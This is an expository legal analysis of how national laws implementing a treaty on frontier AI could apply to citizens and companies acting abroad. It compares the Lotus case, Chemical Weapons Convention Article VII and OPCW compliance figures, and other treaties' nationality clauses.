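# Nationality-based extraterritorial jurisdiction in national laws implementing an AI treaty

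## When a state may apply its law to conduct abroad

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's authority to govern people, property or events outside its borders. When a state claims that authority because the person or company acting has its nationality, lawyers call it nationality jurisdiction. States use it to prosecute citizens who commit torture abroad, and a few, including the United States, use it to tax citizens who live overseas. It matters for artificial intelligence because a treaty limiting the most advanced systems would restrict an activity that a company can spread over several countries.

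A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, the States Parties. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in 1927 that international law "governs relations between independent States". An AI company is not a party to a treaty, so it cannot breach one. If governments agreed to forbid any training run (the computation that sets an AI model's parameters) above a certain size, each would still need an implementing statute, a national law that turns the state's promise into a duty on firms and people. Some constitutions let courts apply treaties directly, but even there prosecutors generally need a statute that defines the offence and fixes the penalty. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to pass implementing laws. So does the fullest draft AI treaty to date, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,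 which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation.

No treaty limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is yet in force. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later, he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A treaty cannot do that without national law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and noted that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments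 or broad principles. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist.

A case in the notes to Article VIII, which restricts research, shows why the reach of the statutes matters. A company based in state A employs an engineer in state B, who controls chips in a data centre in state C over a network. The company pays for a training run above the treaty limit, and the engineer starts it from B. The notes do not give the engineer's citizenship or address what happens if one of the three states never joined the treaty, and both points matter a good deal to how far the statutes reach.

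### Prescribing, adjudicating and enforcing

Lawyers split jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to given conduct or persons. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to decide a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the ability "to induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance" (American Society of International Law, *Benchbook on International Law*, 2014), which in practice means arrest, search and seizure.

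A state may often prescribe rules for conduct abroad, but it may rarely enforce them there without the other state's consent. In *International jurisdiction law*, the legal scholar Ryngaert describes enforcement abroad as generally not allowed, though he notes that this rule has been challenged in cyberspace. A state that cannot get cooperation may therefore be unable to enforce a valid law. Conversely, unlawful enforcement abroad does not always prevent a state's courts from trying the person seized. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, but a court in Jerusalem still tried him.

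In the three-state case, A's parliament may forbid the company to order the run anywhere in the world. A's courts may fine the company, and A's officials may seize its bank accounts and offices at home. None of this entitles A's police to enter the data centre in C and switch off the chips.

### The Lotus judgment

The leading case on how far states may extend their laws arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926 between the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International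 Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to prosecute, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in the Lotus case (1927). Under the judgment, a state may not enforce its law abroad, or otherwise "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", unless a rule permits it. But the judgment also says that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to prescribe law for persons and acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions.

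Lawyers have argued over that permissive rule ever since. The International Court of Justice lists six dissenting opinions alongside the judgment. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, Loder held that it follows plainly from the independence of states that no national criminal law can have binding effect outside the national territory. That was too strict even for 1927 because, as the majority observed, nearly all legal systems punished some offences committed abroad. But according to Ryngaert, the majority's rule does not fully reflect what states do. Practice follows a 1935 Harvard research project, under which a state needs a recognised ground before it makes law for conduct abroad.

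The Court hardly needed the broad formula to decide the case. It said that either side's approach led to the same inquiry, and it found that Turkey could rely on territory because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated as Turkish soil. States later reversed the result for collisions in the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, under which a ship's officer can be prosecuted only by the state whose flag the ship flies or by the officer's state of nationality.

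The disagreement over whether a state needs permission to apply its law abroad matters little for a statute aimed at the state's own citizens. Even the restrictive view, as the judgment described it, made an exception for "extraterritorial jurisdiction over nationals". A state therefore has permission to bind its citizens abroad under a strict reading of international law, and needs none under a generous reading of Lotus. The disagreement matters when a statute reaches foreigners acting abroad.

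### The grounds for prescribing

Nobody disputes in principle that territory is the basic ground for jurisdiction, but it is unclear how much of an activity must happen inside the border. In criminal law, states commonly claim jurisdiction if any constituent element of the offence took place at home, whether the crime began there (subjective territoriality) or ended there (objective territoriality). Each state defines those elements for itself, so the wording of an AI statute can change its reach even if it never mentions foreign countries. A law that forbids only "carrying out" a training run applies where someone runs it, while a law that also forbids ordering or financing one covers a head office that does so from home, even if the run takes place abroad.

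There are limits to how slight a territorial link can be, but American courts have found a sufficient link in an email that passed through a server in the United States and in a dollar payment that cleared through a New York bank. Ryngaert thinks such fleeting contacts are problematic because the people concerned could not have foreseen that American law would apply, but he also reports that other states have hardly protested.

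The effects ground goes further, because no element of the conduct has to occur at home. The Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, accepts jurisdiction over conduct with "a substantial effect" within a state's territory (reprinted on H2O's open casebook page *Chua Han Mow v. United States*). States have used this reasoning mainly in competition law, against foreign cartels that raise prices for domestic buyers, and it caused repeated clashes between the United States and Europe in the late twentieth century. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone can support a criminal charge. The effects ground suits AI laws on foreign suppliers, whose products are on the domestic market. It is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the data centre, because the model has not yet affected anyone, however dangerous it may be.

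Under the protective principle, a state may apply its law to foreign conduct that threatens its security or the working of its government, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. International law does not define what counts as a threat, and governments have exploited this vagueness. Article 38 of the Hong Kong national security law of 2020 covers offences that non-residents commit against Hong Kong from outside it, which on a literal reading includes foreigners who criticise Chinese policy from their own countries. A government convinced that a large training run endangers its survival could reasonably invoke the principle, but every other government could do the same for that run, and each could define the danger differently.

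Universality requires no link to the prosecuting state. It rests on the gravity of the crime, as with genocide or torture, and on treaties whose parties agree to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their soil. Prosecutions are rare. Building a forbidden AI model is not among these crimes, although Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence. A prosecute-or-extradite clause in an AI treaty would be more modest, but would operate only between the parties and could not be invoked against nationals of states that did not join.

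Some states also claim jurisdiction because the victim was their national. France attacked this ground in the Lotus case, and the Court reserved its opinion on it. A training run has no victims until it hurts somebody, so this ground adds nothing to a law meant to prevent that harm.

### Nationality, and the difference between a right and a duty

Nationality is about as secure a basis as a state can have for applying its law to individuals abroad. The H2O casebook's page on *United States v. Walczak* reprints the Restatement's rule that international law recognises a state's power to prescribe law for "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". Ryngaert calls the principle largely uncontested.

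The reasons for the nationality principle are less settled than the rule itself. The traditional reason is that some constitutions forbid the extradition of citizens, so a person could commit a crime abroad, return home and face no court anywhere. If the engineer in B is a citizen of A and returns there, A may be unable to extradite her and, without a law covering her conduct abroad, unable to try her either. Another reason is allegiance, the idea that citizens owe their state's laws some respect in return for its protection abroad. Critics answer that a crime in a distant country does not disturb public order at home, and a few reject the principle for that reason. Ryngaert accepts the criticism of the allegiance argument but finds other support for the principle, for instance that the host state (where the conduct happens) may expect the home state to take responsibility for its own citizens.

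The critics' point is weaker for AI than for ordinary theft. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour international agreements partly because harm from AI cannot be confined to one jurisdiction. If that is right, a citizen of A who trains a dangerous model in C endangers A too. Anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will also think A has a weaker interest in applying its law to that citizen.

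Many states limit nationality jurisdiction. Common-law countries tend to reserve it for serious offences, while others require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime both at home and where it took place. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law requires either restriction, so an AI statute could drop them. States also apply nationality jurisdiction to companies and other legal persons incorporated at home. Other governments protested when the United States extended it to foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

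The recognised grounds of jurisdiction permit a state to apply its law to conduct abroad, but no general rule requires it to do so. A state is obliged to only if it has made a further commitment, and treaties differ on whether they impose one. The UN Convention against Torture obliges its parties to establish jurisdiction over their nationals, while the UN Convention against Corruption generally only allows it. An AI treaty that said nothing about nationals would leave each party free to limit its statute to conduct within its territory.

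### The three-state case under each ground

The table applies the grounds to the company in A, the engineer in B and the chips in C.

| Ground | Which state can act | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | C over the computation and the data centre; B over the engineer's commands; A over the order and the payment | A and B depend on how their statutes define the offence |
| Nationality | A over the company; the engineer's state of citizenship over the engineer | Arrest or seizure abroad needs the host state's consent |
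| Effects | Any state where the model is sold or does substantial damage | Usually arises only after training is over |
| Protection | Any state that treats the run as a threat to its security | Other states may reject the claim and refuse to help |
| Universality | None at present | Would need a new international crime or a treaty clause |

Suppose a company in State A has an engineer in State B start a large training run at a data centre in State C, and each state's law forbids only carrying out such a run on its own territory. A's law does not apply because no run takes place there. In B, a defence lawyer would argue that the engineer only typed commands there and the run took place elsewhere. If C is a State Party and enforces its law, it can shut down the run and punish the data-centre operator, who may have known little about what the customer was computing. C cannot reach the company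 or the engineer unless A or B cooperates, and the company and the engineer can try again with chips in a fourth country.

The problem is worse if C never joined, because the run may then break no law anywhere, even though A's company paid for it and every State Party has followed its own statute exactly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) deliberately assumes such a world, in which the NATO members and China sign but some states with smaller but real AI capability do not. Scher and colleagues try to make such cases rarer by proposing restrictions on the sale of AI chips to non-parties.

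Careful territorial drafting would close much of this gap. If A's statute forbids ordering and funding the run, and B's forbids operating one remotely, each state can prosecute what happened on its own territory without claiming power over conduct abroad. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly does this by listing funding, hosting and supervising among the forbidden forms of help with prohibited research.

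Such drafting cannot reach a citizen who leaves the country. Suppose the engineer is a national of A who moves to C, founds a company there with local money and trains the model on local chips. None of this happens in A or B. If C is outside the treaty, nationality is the only firm basis on which any State Party can hold her to the limit. A dual-criminality condition in A's statute would remove even that basis, because she has committed no crime in C.

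## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires and what states enacted

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids governments to do, and to apply its penal law to its own citizens who do those things anywhere in the world. The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 States Parties. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy Article VII's wording and learn from the record of compliance, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, has counted for years how many states passed the laws they promised.

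### The wording of Article VII

The convention does not take effect in national law by itself, as the Director-General explained in the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). Paragraph 1 of Article VII therefore requires every party to adopt "the necessary measures", and to do so "in accordance with its constitutional processes". In a letter to the United Nations, the OPCW (2014) read this as giving states some flexibility in how they meet their obligations. A state may pass a special act or amend its penal code, but it must adopt some measure.

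Subparagraph (a) requires a state to prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from any activity that the convention forbids to a State Party. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are companies and similar bodies. The ban applies regardless of nationality, so a foreign chemist working in the capital has the same duty as a citizen. It also covers any other place under the state's jurisdiction "as recognized by international law", which would include a ship flying the state's flag.

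The prohibitions come mainly from Article I, under which states may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, prepare militarily to use them, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do something the treaty forbids. Parliaments have to turn these promises between governments into offences that a private person can commit, and the treaty's verbs do not always suit that purpose. When the OPCW's preparatory commission wrote a model law in 1996, it added "own" and "possess" so that the law would work against terrorists. Drafters of an AI statute would also need to check whether the AI treaty's verbs suit offences by private people.

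Subparagraph (a) also requires penal legislation. The OPCW accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions to meet this requirement, which helps states where a company cannot be convicted of a crime.

Under subparagraph (b), a state must not permit a forbidden activity "in any place under its control". Control is a question of fact, so the duty can extend to places where the state has no legal title, such as territory its army occupies. The subparagraph mentions neither persons nor penal law, because the duty rests on the state itself. The OPCW took the subparagraph to mean that states should enforce their laws as well as pass them.

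Subparagraph (c) takes the law abroad. Each party must extend the penal legislation it enacted under (a) to any forbidden activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". Nearly every word affects how far the duty goes:

- **"Extend its penal legislation"** means that the offences are the same at home and abroad. A state has no need to write a second list. But only the penal law travels, and the state does not have to license or inspect its citizens' laboratories in other countries.
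- **"Anywhere"** includes the territory of states that never joined. It also includes the territory of other parties, so two states may both have jurisdiction over the same act. Nothing in the subparagraph makes the duty depend on dual criminality.
- **"Natural persons"** leaves out companies. The OPCW confirmed this in 1998, when it described the duty as covering natural persons "as distinct from legal persons".
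- **"Possessing its nationality"** leaves out foreigners who live in the state permanently. A foreign engineer who has worked in a country for twenty years and crosses the border to break the rule is outside that country's duty.
- **"In conformity with international law"** is the vaguest phrase. It may qualify the extension of the law, in which case it reminds states that they cannot send police abroad to enforce it, or it may qualify the nationality, in which case a state could not hand out citizenship to unwilling foreigners and then prosecute them. On either reading it takes little away from the main duty, since nationality is a settled ground for jurisdiction.

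The OPCW warned that an implementing statute must state expressly where and to whom it applies, because some states apply their criminal law to citizens abroad only for a few named crimes. If a parliament copies the convention's prohibitions without saying that they apply abroad, the law will usually cover only conduct within the state's territory.

Paragraph 2 of Article VII requires the parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance. The OPCW listed the states that one case might involve: the state where the offence happened, the state where the suspect lives or is in custody, the suspect's state of nationality, any state that suffered damage, and possibly the Netherlands, where the OPCW has its seat. Assistance and extradition often require dual criminality, even though subparagraph (c) does not. If all the parties have enacted the same prohibitions, they can easily meet that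 condition. If one has not, its courts may have to refuse help. The OPCW added that very different penalties could cause the same problem.

In 1998 the OPCW knew of only one situation in this field that had received any attention, which was leaks of confidential information by its own staff. Inspectors learn trade secrets when they visit chemical plants. If an inspector later leaked them from another country, the inspector's home state might well have a suitable offence in its law, but most states had not extended that offence to nationals abroad. An expert group considered giving the Netherlands concurrent jurisdiction but reached no conclusion. An AI treaty that sent inspectors into data centres would face the same problem, and the secrets there would probably be easier to carry away.

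### The missing duty for companies

The convention does not require a state to apply its laws to its companies' conduct abroad. Article VII gives no reason, and the OPCW gave none when it contrasted natural and legal persons. A plausible explanation is that states disagree about which companies count as their own, and that some do not recognise corporate crime at all. This is an inference from the legal background, not the negotiating record.

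The gap is narrower than it looks, because a company that arranges forbidden work abroad from its head office acts partly on its own state's territory, where subparagraph (a) applies. Article I also forbids assisting, encouraging and inducing, so an order or a payment sent from home can itself be an offence. Subparagraph (c) also covers the company's managers abroad as individuals if they are citizens of its home state.

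The earlier example involved a company in state A, an engineer in state B and chips in state C. Under an AI treaty that copied Article VII, A would have to forbid ordering or funding the run, and B would have to forbid starting it. If C joined the treaty, it would have to forbid the computation itself. The engineer's state of citizenship would also have to forbid her part.

Suppose the company opens a branch in C, which is outside the treaty, and hires local managers who are not citizens of A. It gives them a general budget and lets them decide what to train, and they start a training run that nobody in A ordered or knew about. Subparagraph (a) hardly applies. Subparagraph (c) does not apply, because it covers only natural persons and the only national of A involved is the company. This omission may be tolerable in a chemical weapons treaty, but it is more serious for frontier AI, where a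 company typically owns the model, pays for the chips and has the assets from which a court could collect a fine.

### The OPCW's model clauses

The OPCW's guidance to parliaments has not been consistent on this point. The 1996 model law began its prohibitions with "No person shall" and ended with a clause extending them to "acts or omissions by a national" outside the state's territory. The clause used "national" rather than "natural person", so a court could apply it to a company in a legal system that treats companies as nationals. A later OPCW checklist, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, likewise calls for extraterritorial application "to nationals" without specifying whether they are natural or legal persons.

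The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) is more precise and, for companies, narrower. Its clause 6.15 applies to any "natural person" who does something abroad that would have been an offence at home. The law treats the act as though it had happened at home if the person is a national or the place was under the state's control. The second condition also covers foreigners, and so implements part of subparagraph (b). A footnote elsewhere in the kit advises states to ensure that "person" in the offences includes legal persons. A company can therefore commit the offences at home, but clause 6.15 does not extend them to its conduct abroad. The OPCW presents these provisions as illustrations, and says that only the convention and the decisions made under it are authoritative.

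When a law treats an act committed abroad as if it had been committed at home, the prosecutor does not need to prove what the law was in the other country, so the absence of a foreign prohibition is no defence. A state would need such a rule to prosecute an engineer who emigrates to a country outside the treaty.

The clause also causes a problem wherever a treaty permits some activity under licence. The kit allows the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group, for purposes such as medical research if the enacting state's authority has licensed the facility. If a citizen of A works in a laboratory in B under a licence from B, the clause treats her work as if she had done it in A, where it has no licence. Read literally, this makes her an offender although both states are complying with the treaty. A sensible court would probably avoid that result, but an AI statute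 should not rely on courts to do so. If State Parties license large training runs, each statute should recognise licences from other parties.

The convention is much stricter about activity in states that have not joined it. Its Verification Annex, which contains the detailed rules on chemicals and inspections, bars each party from making, obtaining, keeping or using Schedule 1 chemicals there, whatever the purpose. The OPCW turned this into a separate offence for "any person" who does these things in a non-party's territory. It is unclear whether the offence covers a domestic company acting there. The offence describes conduct abroad and "person" should include companies, but the general clause on conduct abroad mentions only natural persons.

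An AI treaty could use the same device by banning outright any frontier training runs in states outside the treaty, so prosecutors would not have to argue about thresholds or purposes. States were slower to enact the Convention's version of this rule than the ordinary nationality clause. According to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), 102 parties had fully prohibited the relevant activities in non-party states, while 116 had extended their penal law to nationals abroad.

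### What parliaments enacted

In the United States, section 229(c) of title 18 of the United States Code applies the chemical weapons offence to conduct inside the country, conduct abroad by a US national, conduct abroad against a US national, and conduct anywhere against property that the US government owns, leases or uses. The last two grounds go beyond Article VII, because the offender can be a foreigner. The statute is less clear about companies. Its definition of "person" includes corporations, but it takes its definition of "national" from immigration law, which refers to citizens and people who owe permanent allegiance to the United States, terms that fit human beings. A prosecutor pursuing an American corporation for conduct entirely abroad would have a much easier case if the victims were American.

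The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 expressly covers companies. Section 2 creates the main offences, and section 3 applies them to acts outside the country by UK nationals, Scottish partnerships, and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. The government may extend the list by order to bodies incorporated in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and British colonies. Parliament thus covered companies' acts abroad in a few words, though the convention does not require it. Section 3 does not reach a British company's foreign subsidiary, since that is a separate body incorporated elsewhere. Using the place of incorporation let the drafters avoid most of the question of which companies belong to a state.

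Sweden went further still and claimed universal jurisdiction. The provision of its criminal code that the OPCW quoted in 1998 let Swedish courts try a crime against the convention committed abroad "irrespective of the perpetrator's nationality". By 2014 the OPCW listed Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland among the states that had done the same. It told the United Nations that the convention neither requires nor prohibits universal jurisdiction, and that most parties had kept to the convention's explicit requirements. It also said it had found no state using its chemical weapons statute to prosecute anyone on that basis.

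| Text | Citizens abroad | Domestic companies abroad | Foreigners abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article VII(1)(c) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| 1996 model law | Yes | Only if "national" includes companies | No |
| 2010 kit, clause 6.15 | Yes | No | Only in places under the state's control |
| United States, section 229(c) | Yes | Doubtful, unless the victim is a US national or the target is US government property | If the victim is a US national or the target is US government property |
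| United Kingdom, section 3 | Yes | Yes, if incorporated in the UK | No |
| Sweden, as quoted in 1998 | Yes | Companies not mentioned | Yes |

Article VII sets a minimum, and these three countries each exceeded it in a different way. National laws could vary similarly under an AI treaty that copied it. The British clause is probably the most useful precedent, because it covers British companies acting abroad, which Article VII does not require, without claiming authority over foreigners. But if only some parties follow the British example, a corporate group could avoid such a law by running its foreign branches from a parent company in a party that did not.

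### How many states complied

Eighteen months after the convention took effect, it had 119 parties, and only 40 of them had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. The OPCW judged that 26 of the texts it had reviewed were comprehensive enough to implement the convention effectively. Only 18 extended the penal law to nationals abroad. Some texts were still being translated, so the true number may have been a little higher.

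Later counts are much better.

| Date | Parties reporting that their penal law reaches nationals abroad | Share of all parties |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 18 (from texts reviewed) | 15% |
| April 2011 | 114 | 61% |
| July 2012 | 116 | 62% |
| April 2014 | 121 | 64% |
| July 2024 | 131, and 7 in part | 68% |
| July 2025 | 132, and 9 in part | 68% |

The July 2024 figures come from the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) and the 2025 figures from its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Both reports also cover a broader set of "initial measures" that every party needs, even if it has no chemical industry to declare: definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, extraterritorial application, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In July 2024,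 128 parties (66%) had all of these measures, and a year later 130 (67%) did.

By July 2025, 166 parties had reported some implementing legislation and 27 had reported none. Of the 166, 141 had a full or partial clause on nationals abroad, so about 25 had passed a law without one. In July 2024, Bahrain, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Cook Islands, Ecuador and Honduras had reported every initial measure except this clause. The OPCW's 2012 tables already listed Bahrain as having prohibitions and penalties but no extraterritorial clause. A parliament can easily assume that making chemical weapons a crime at home is enough.

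The figures rest largely on governments' own reports. For the 2025 edition, 136 states answered the OPCW's request for information, and for the others it generally kept the previous entry. Some states reported less complete laws than they had the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping in their ministries. Such corrections may explain why its count for 2013 (122) is higher than the one it gave the United Nations in April 2014. The indicator covers only natural persons, so it does not show how many states followed Britain in covering companies.

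A count of states is also a poor measure of risk. It gives Eritrea, which had reported no draft law, the same weight as China, France, Germany or India, each of which had reported every initial measure by 2024. For an AI treaty, the clause on nationals matters most in the few countries that produce most of the skilled engineers and companies. If those countries enacted it, a compliance rate of 68% might do little harm, but a major gap in one of them could do great harm even if 95% of states complied.

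### The action plan and its results

In October 2003 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members meet, adopted a plan of action on Article VII. The plan included a request that governments send the OPCW the full texts of their laws, so that officials could check the laws themselves and not just a statement that they existed. In November 2005 the Conference adopted a follow-up decision, calling it imperative that the remaining states meet their obligations "without delay". In a further decision in 2009, it asked the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, to publish annual reports on the subject. In 2013 the parties replaced the old criteria, which they considered obsolete and ineffective, with the present list of initial measures. The OPCW's figure of 88 parties covering "all key areas" in 2012 therefore cannot be compared with the later totals, because the old criteria included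 controls on industrial plants that many states do not have.

Most of the effort since then has gone into practical help. The OPCW reviews draft statutes, runs forums where officials look for gaps in their own laws, pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones, and invites influential politicians from states where a bill has stalled. It also sends reminders, but only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation answered in 2025. Twenty-five of the 27 had told the OPCW at some point that a draft existed, and some of those drafts had been stalled for years.

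The treaty allows stronger steps. The Executive Council, a smaller governing body, can ask a state to correct a breach within a set time, and Article XII provides for sanctions. The OPCW's annual overview describes assistance and follow-up rather than punishment. This approach is understandable when the state in breach is small and has few lawyers and no chemical weapons, but it means a government that ignores Article VII faces very few consequences.

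The plan probably helped. The number of parties with a clause on nationals abroad rose from 18 in 1998 to 114 in 2011, and the plan fell in the middle of that period. But the convention's membership also grew by more than half in those years, the 1998 figure came from a review of texts while later ones rely on self-reporting, and governments would have passed some of the laws anyway. Since 2011 the number has grown by little more than one state a year. In March 2026, almost 29 years after the convention took effect, the Executive Council was still hearing a progress report on Article VII obligations (OPCW, 2026).

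That pace would be hard to accept for AI, where the regulated activity may change radically in two or three years. Negotiators could require each state to have its statute in force before it joins, or before it receives the treaty's benefits. Either rule would delay membership, which might be unworkable for a treaty that needs many members quickly. Still, the chemical weapons record suggests that if states can join on a promise to legislate later, a good number will take a long time to do so.

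Keeping the statutes up to date has been harder than passing them. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in the national law of only 82 of the 193 parties. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 either had not acted or had not reported whether they had. How easily a state can update its law depends largely on how the law was written. Some statutes refer directly to the treaty's list, while others reproduce the list in an annex that must be amended when the list changes.

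An AI treaty would almost certainly need to revise its technical limits more often, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. If one party's statute names a fixed number of operations and another's refers to the limit currently in force under the treaty, the two will soon forbid different training runs. Under the nationality clause, two engineers at the same data centre in a third country could then face different limits because they hold different passports.

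## How other treaties word the duty to cover nationals

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to apply its law to its citizens abroad. Many treaties are less strict. The 2001 cybercrime convention lets states opt out, the 1997 bribery convention imposes this duty only on states that already prosecute their citizens for other crimes committed abroad, and several United Nations crime conventions permit states to cover their citizens abroad but do not require it. Two weapons treaties refer to "jurisdiction" and "control" instead of nationality. All of these treaties oblige a state to deal with conduct on its own territory, so the differences affect only what its citizens and companies do elsewhere.

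### Clauses that require it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Its Article III, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires each party to prohibit "natural persons possessing its nationality from undertaking any such activity anywhere". The duty has no dual-criminality condition, so it applies even where the host state allows nuclear tests. Like Article VII, it does not cover corporations abroad, as the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, *Article III*, confirms.

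Unlike Article VII, the test ban does not expressly require penal legislation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators agreed that states must penalise people and companies that break the ban at home, but may choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties. States presumably have the same choice for citizens who break it abroad. However, a state that chose civil fines could rarely obtain an offender's extradition and would usually have to wait for the offender to come home.

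Article I of the treaty obliges a party to "prohibit and prevent" explosions in any place under its jurisdiction or control, while Article III obliges it only to prohibit its citizens from causing them elsewhere. If a citizen takes part in a test abroad, her state has met its obligation as long as its law forbade her to do so and it acts against her when she returns. An AI treaty could sensibly copy this division. A government can send inspectors to a data centre at home but not to one abroad, so it would be odd to hold it responsible for failing to stop a training run there.

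The test ban has never entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. There is therefore no record of compliance to compare with the one for chemical weapons. Parliaments can still legislate before a treaty enters into force. Canada passed its *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* in 1998, two years after the treaty opened for signature, and in June 2026 the schedule that reproduces the treaty was still not in force.

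In the 1990s, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, borrowing heavily from Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pearson and Sims (1999), in *Article X*, compared the April 1999 draft with the chemical weapons text and found them closely parallel. The draft would have required states to prohibit their nationals, again only "natural persons", from doing anything the convention forbids, anywhere in the world, and it had no dual-criminality condition.

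The negotiators had nonetheless weakened the wording they borrowed. The requirement to pass penal legislation and the whole clause on nationals were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Under the draft, parties also "may, where requested" give each other legal assistance, whereas the chemical weapons text uses "shall". Pearson and Sims warned that leaving out penal legislation would suggest that biological weapons mattered less than chemical ones. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

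### A duty with a right to opt out

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime obliges its parties to criminalise hacking, computer fraud and similar offences. By February 2025 it had 78 parties, including the United States (Scher-Zagier, 2025, *Jurisdictional Creep*). Article 22 requires each party to be able to prosecute its nationals for committing these offences abroad, with two limits.

One limit is dual criminality. The explanatory report of the Council of Europe, which drew up the convention, states that the duty applies if the conduct is also an offence where it took place. It also applies if the conduct took place "outside the territorial jurisdiction of any State", where there is no local law to compare. The drafters decided against a special provision for satellites partly because of this rule. Under an AI treaty, the same words would cover an engineer who trained a model on a ship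 in international waters or in an orbiting data centre.

The other limit is that a party may opt out of the nationality ground, though not the territorial one, by entering a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty. The United States did this when it ratified in 2006, explaining that its law gives no general jurisdiction over these offences when its citizens commit them abroad. If an AI treaty had the same opt-out, the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, could join without accepting the nationality clause.

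The convention also requires states to make companies liable for its offences. It does not specify whether a company is a "national" under Article 22, so a state could plausibly read the duty to prosecute conduct abroad as covering only individuals.

The dual-criminality condition is a bigger problem for an AI treaty than the opt-out, because states would have no duty to cover their nationals' conduct in a non-party state that allows it. The Budapest wording would therefore require states to cover their nationals mainly in places where local prosecutors could already act.

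### A duty that depends on how the state treats other crimes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a different approach in its *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997). Article 4(2) applies to "each Party which has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad" and requires it to extend that jurisdiction to foreign bribery "according to the same principles". A state without such jurisdiction has no duty under this clause.

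A state's own "principles" of jurisdiction can weaken this duty. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) explain that these principles include any dual-criminality rule the state has, though an act meets that rule if it was unlawful where it occurred, even under a differently worded statute. If a state applies nationality jurisdiction only to certain kinds of offence, its principles also include its reasons for choosing them. A state that covers murder and treason abroad but no economic crime could argue that its principles exclude bribery.

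Article 4(4) partly makes up for this weakness by requiring each party to review whether its basis for jurisdiction is effective against foreign bribery, and to take remedial steps if it is not. The parties also examine each other's laws through a working group. Canada adopted nationality jurisdiction over foreign bribery after one such evaluation, according to the OECD's *The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery* (2016), and Finland dropped its dual-criminality requirement. The treaty's text does not require either change, and the OECD survey does not show how much the reviews contributed to them.

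Article 2 of this convention obliges states to make companies liable for foreign bribery, though not necessarily under criminal law. It does not set how far that liability extends to acts committed abroad, and national laws vary. In the 2016 survey, the OECD found that at least 23 of the 41 parties could hold a domestic company liable for bribery committed entirely abroad. For 16 others, its working group had made no finding.

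Even the figure of 23 is generous, because it appears to include Bulgaria, Chile and Germany, where the survey found that a case against a company for acts abroad depended on jurisdiction over the individual who paid the bribe. If a Bulgarian company used a foreign employee to pay a bribe outside Bulgaria, Bulgaria could not prosecute the company. The working group called this "a major shortcoming". Some of these laws may have changed since 2016, but an AI developer with an international staff could exploit such a rule by having a foreign employee start the run abroad.

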